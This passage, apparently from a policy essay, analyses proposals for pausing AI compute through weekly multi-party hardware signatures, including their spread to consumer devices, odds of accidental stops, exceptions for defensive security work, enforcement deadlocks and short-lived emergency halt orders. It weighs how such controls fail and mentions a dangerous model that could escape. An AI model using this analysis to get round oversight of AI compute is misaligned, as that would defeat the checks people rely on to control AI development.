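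The controls might also spread to ordinary devices. Buterin expects people to resist this because a weekly signature would be a nuisance, but most phones and laptops are always online and would fetch the signature without the owner noticing. Plan A estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, could train one frontier model. If consumer production were on course to roughly double, Plan A would consider limiting sales or redesigning the chips so that they could not train AI. Redesigning the chips would be safer because it would require no surveillance.

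### When a check blocks action in an emergency

Buterin's pause is easy to start because any one of the three signers can stop the hardware by withholding its signature. This also makes accidental stops more likely and lets one signer demand concessions in return for signing. If each body independently failed to sign in one week out of a thousand, because of a cyberattack, a strike or a political dispute, the world's large AI computers would stop by accident about once every six years. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that to about once in 6,400 years, but two bodies could then keep the machines running over the third's objections.

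An accidental or mistaken pause could be dangerous because it would stop the data centres that security teams use to find and repair flaws, while an attacker running an open-weight model on exempt computers could continue. A uniform exception for approved defensive programs would reduce this problem without letting the signers favour one company. But somebody would have to choose the programs in advance, and many defensive hacking tools can also be used for attacks.

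If several governments must agree before anyone enforces a rule, a state that was secretly training a forbidden model would refuse to approve action against itself. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique of Plan A, objects that the plan makes compute visible to governments but contains no procedure for deciding what to do with the information. The IAEA had a similar difficulty in North Korea, where finding a discrepancy in the country's nuclear declaration was not enough to make it comply.

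Domestic law can let officials act quickly without letting them act for long. One official could order a company to halt a training run or withdraw a closed model for a few days, and the order would lapse unless a court confirmed it. Britain's double lock already works this way for urgent warrants. A mistaken halt would delay the company, whereas waiting for several approvals could let a dangerous model escape. The law would also have to forbid officials to reissue an order on the same evidence, or they could keep renewing it indefinitely.
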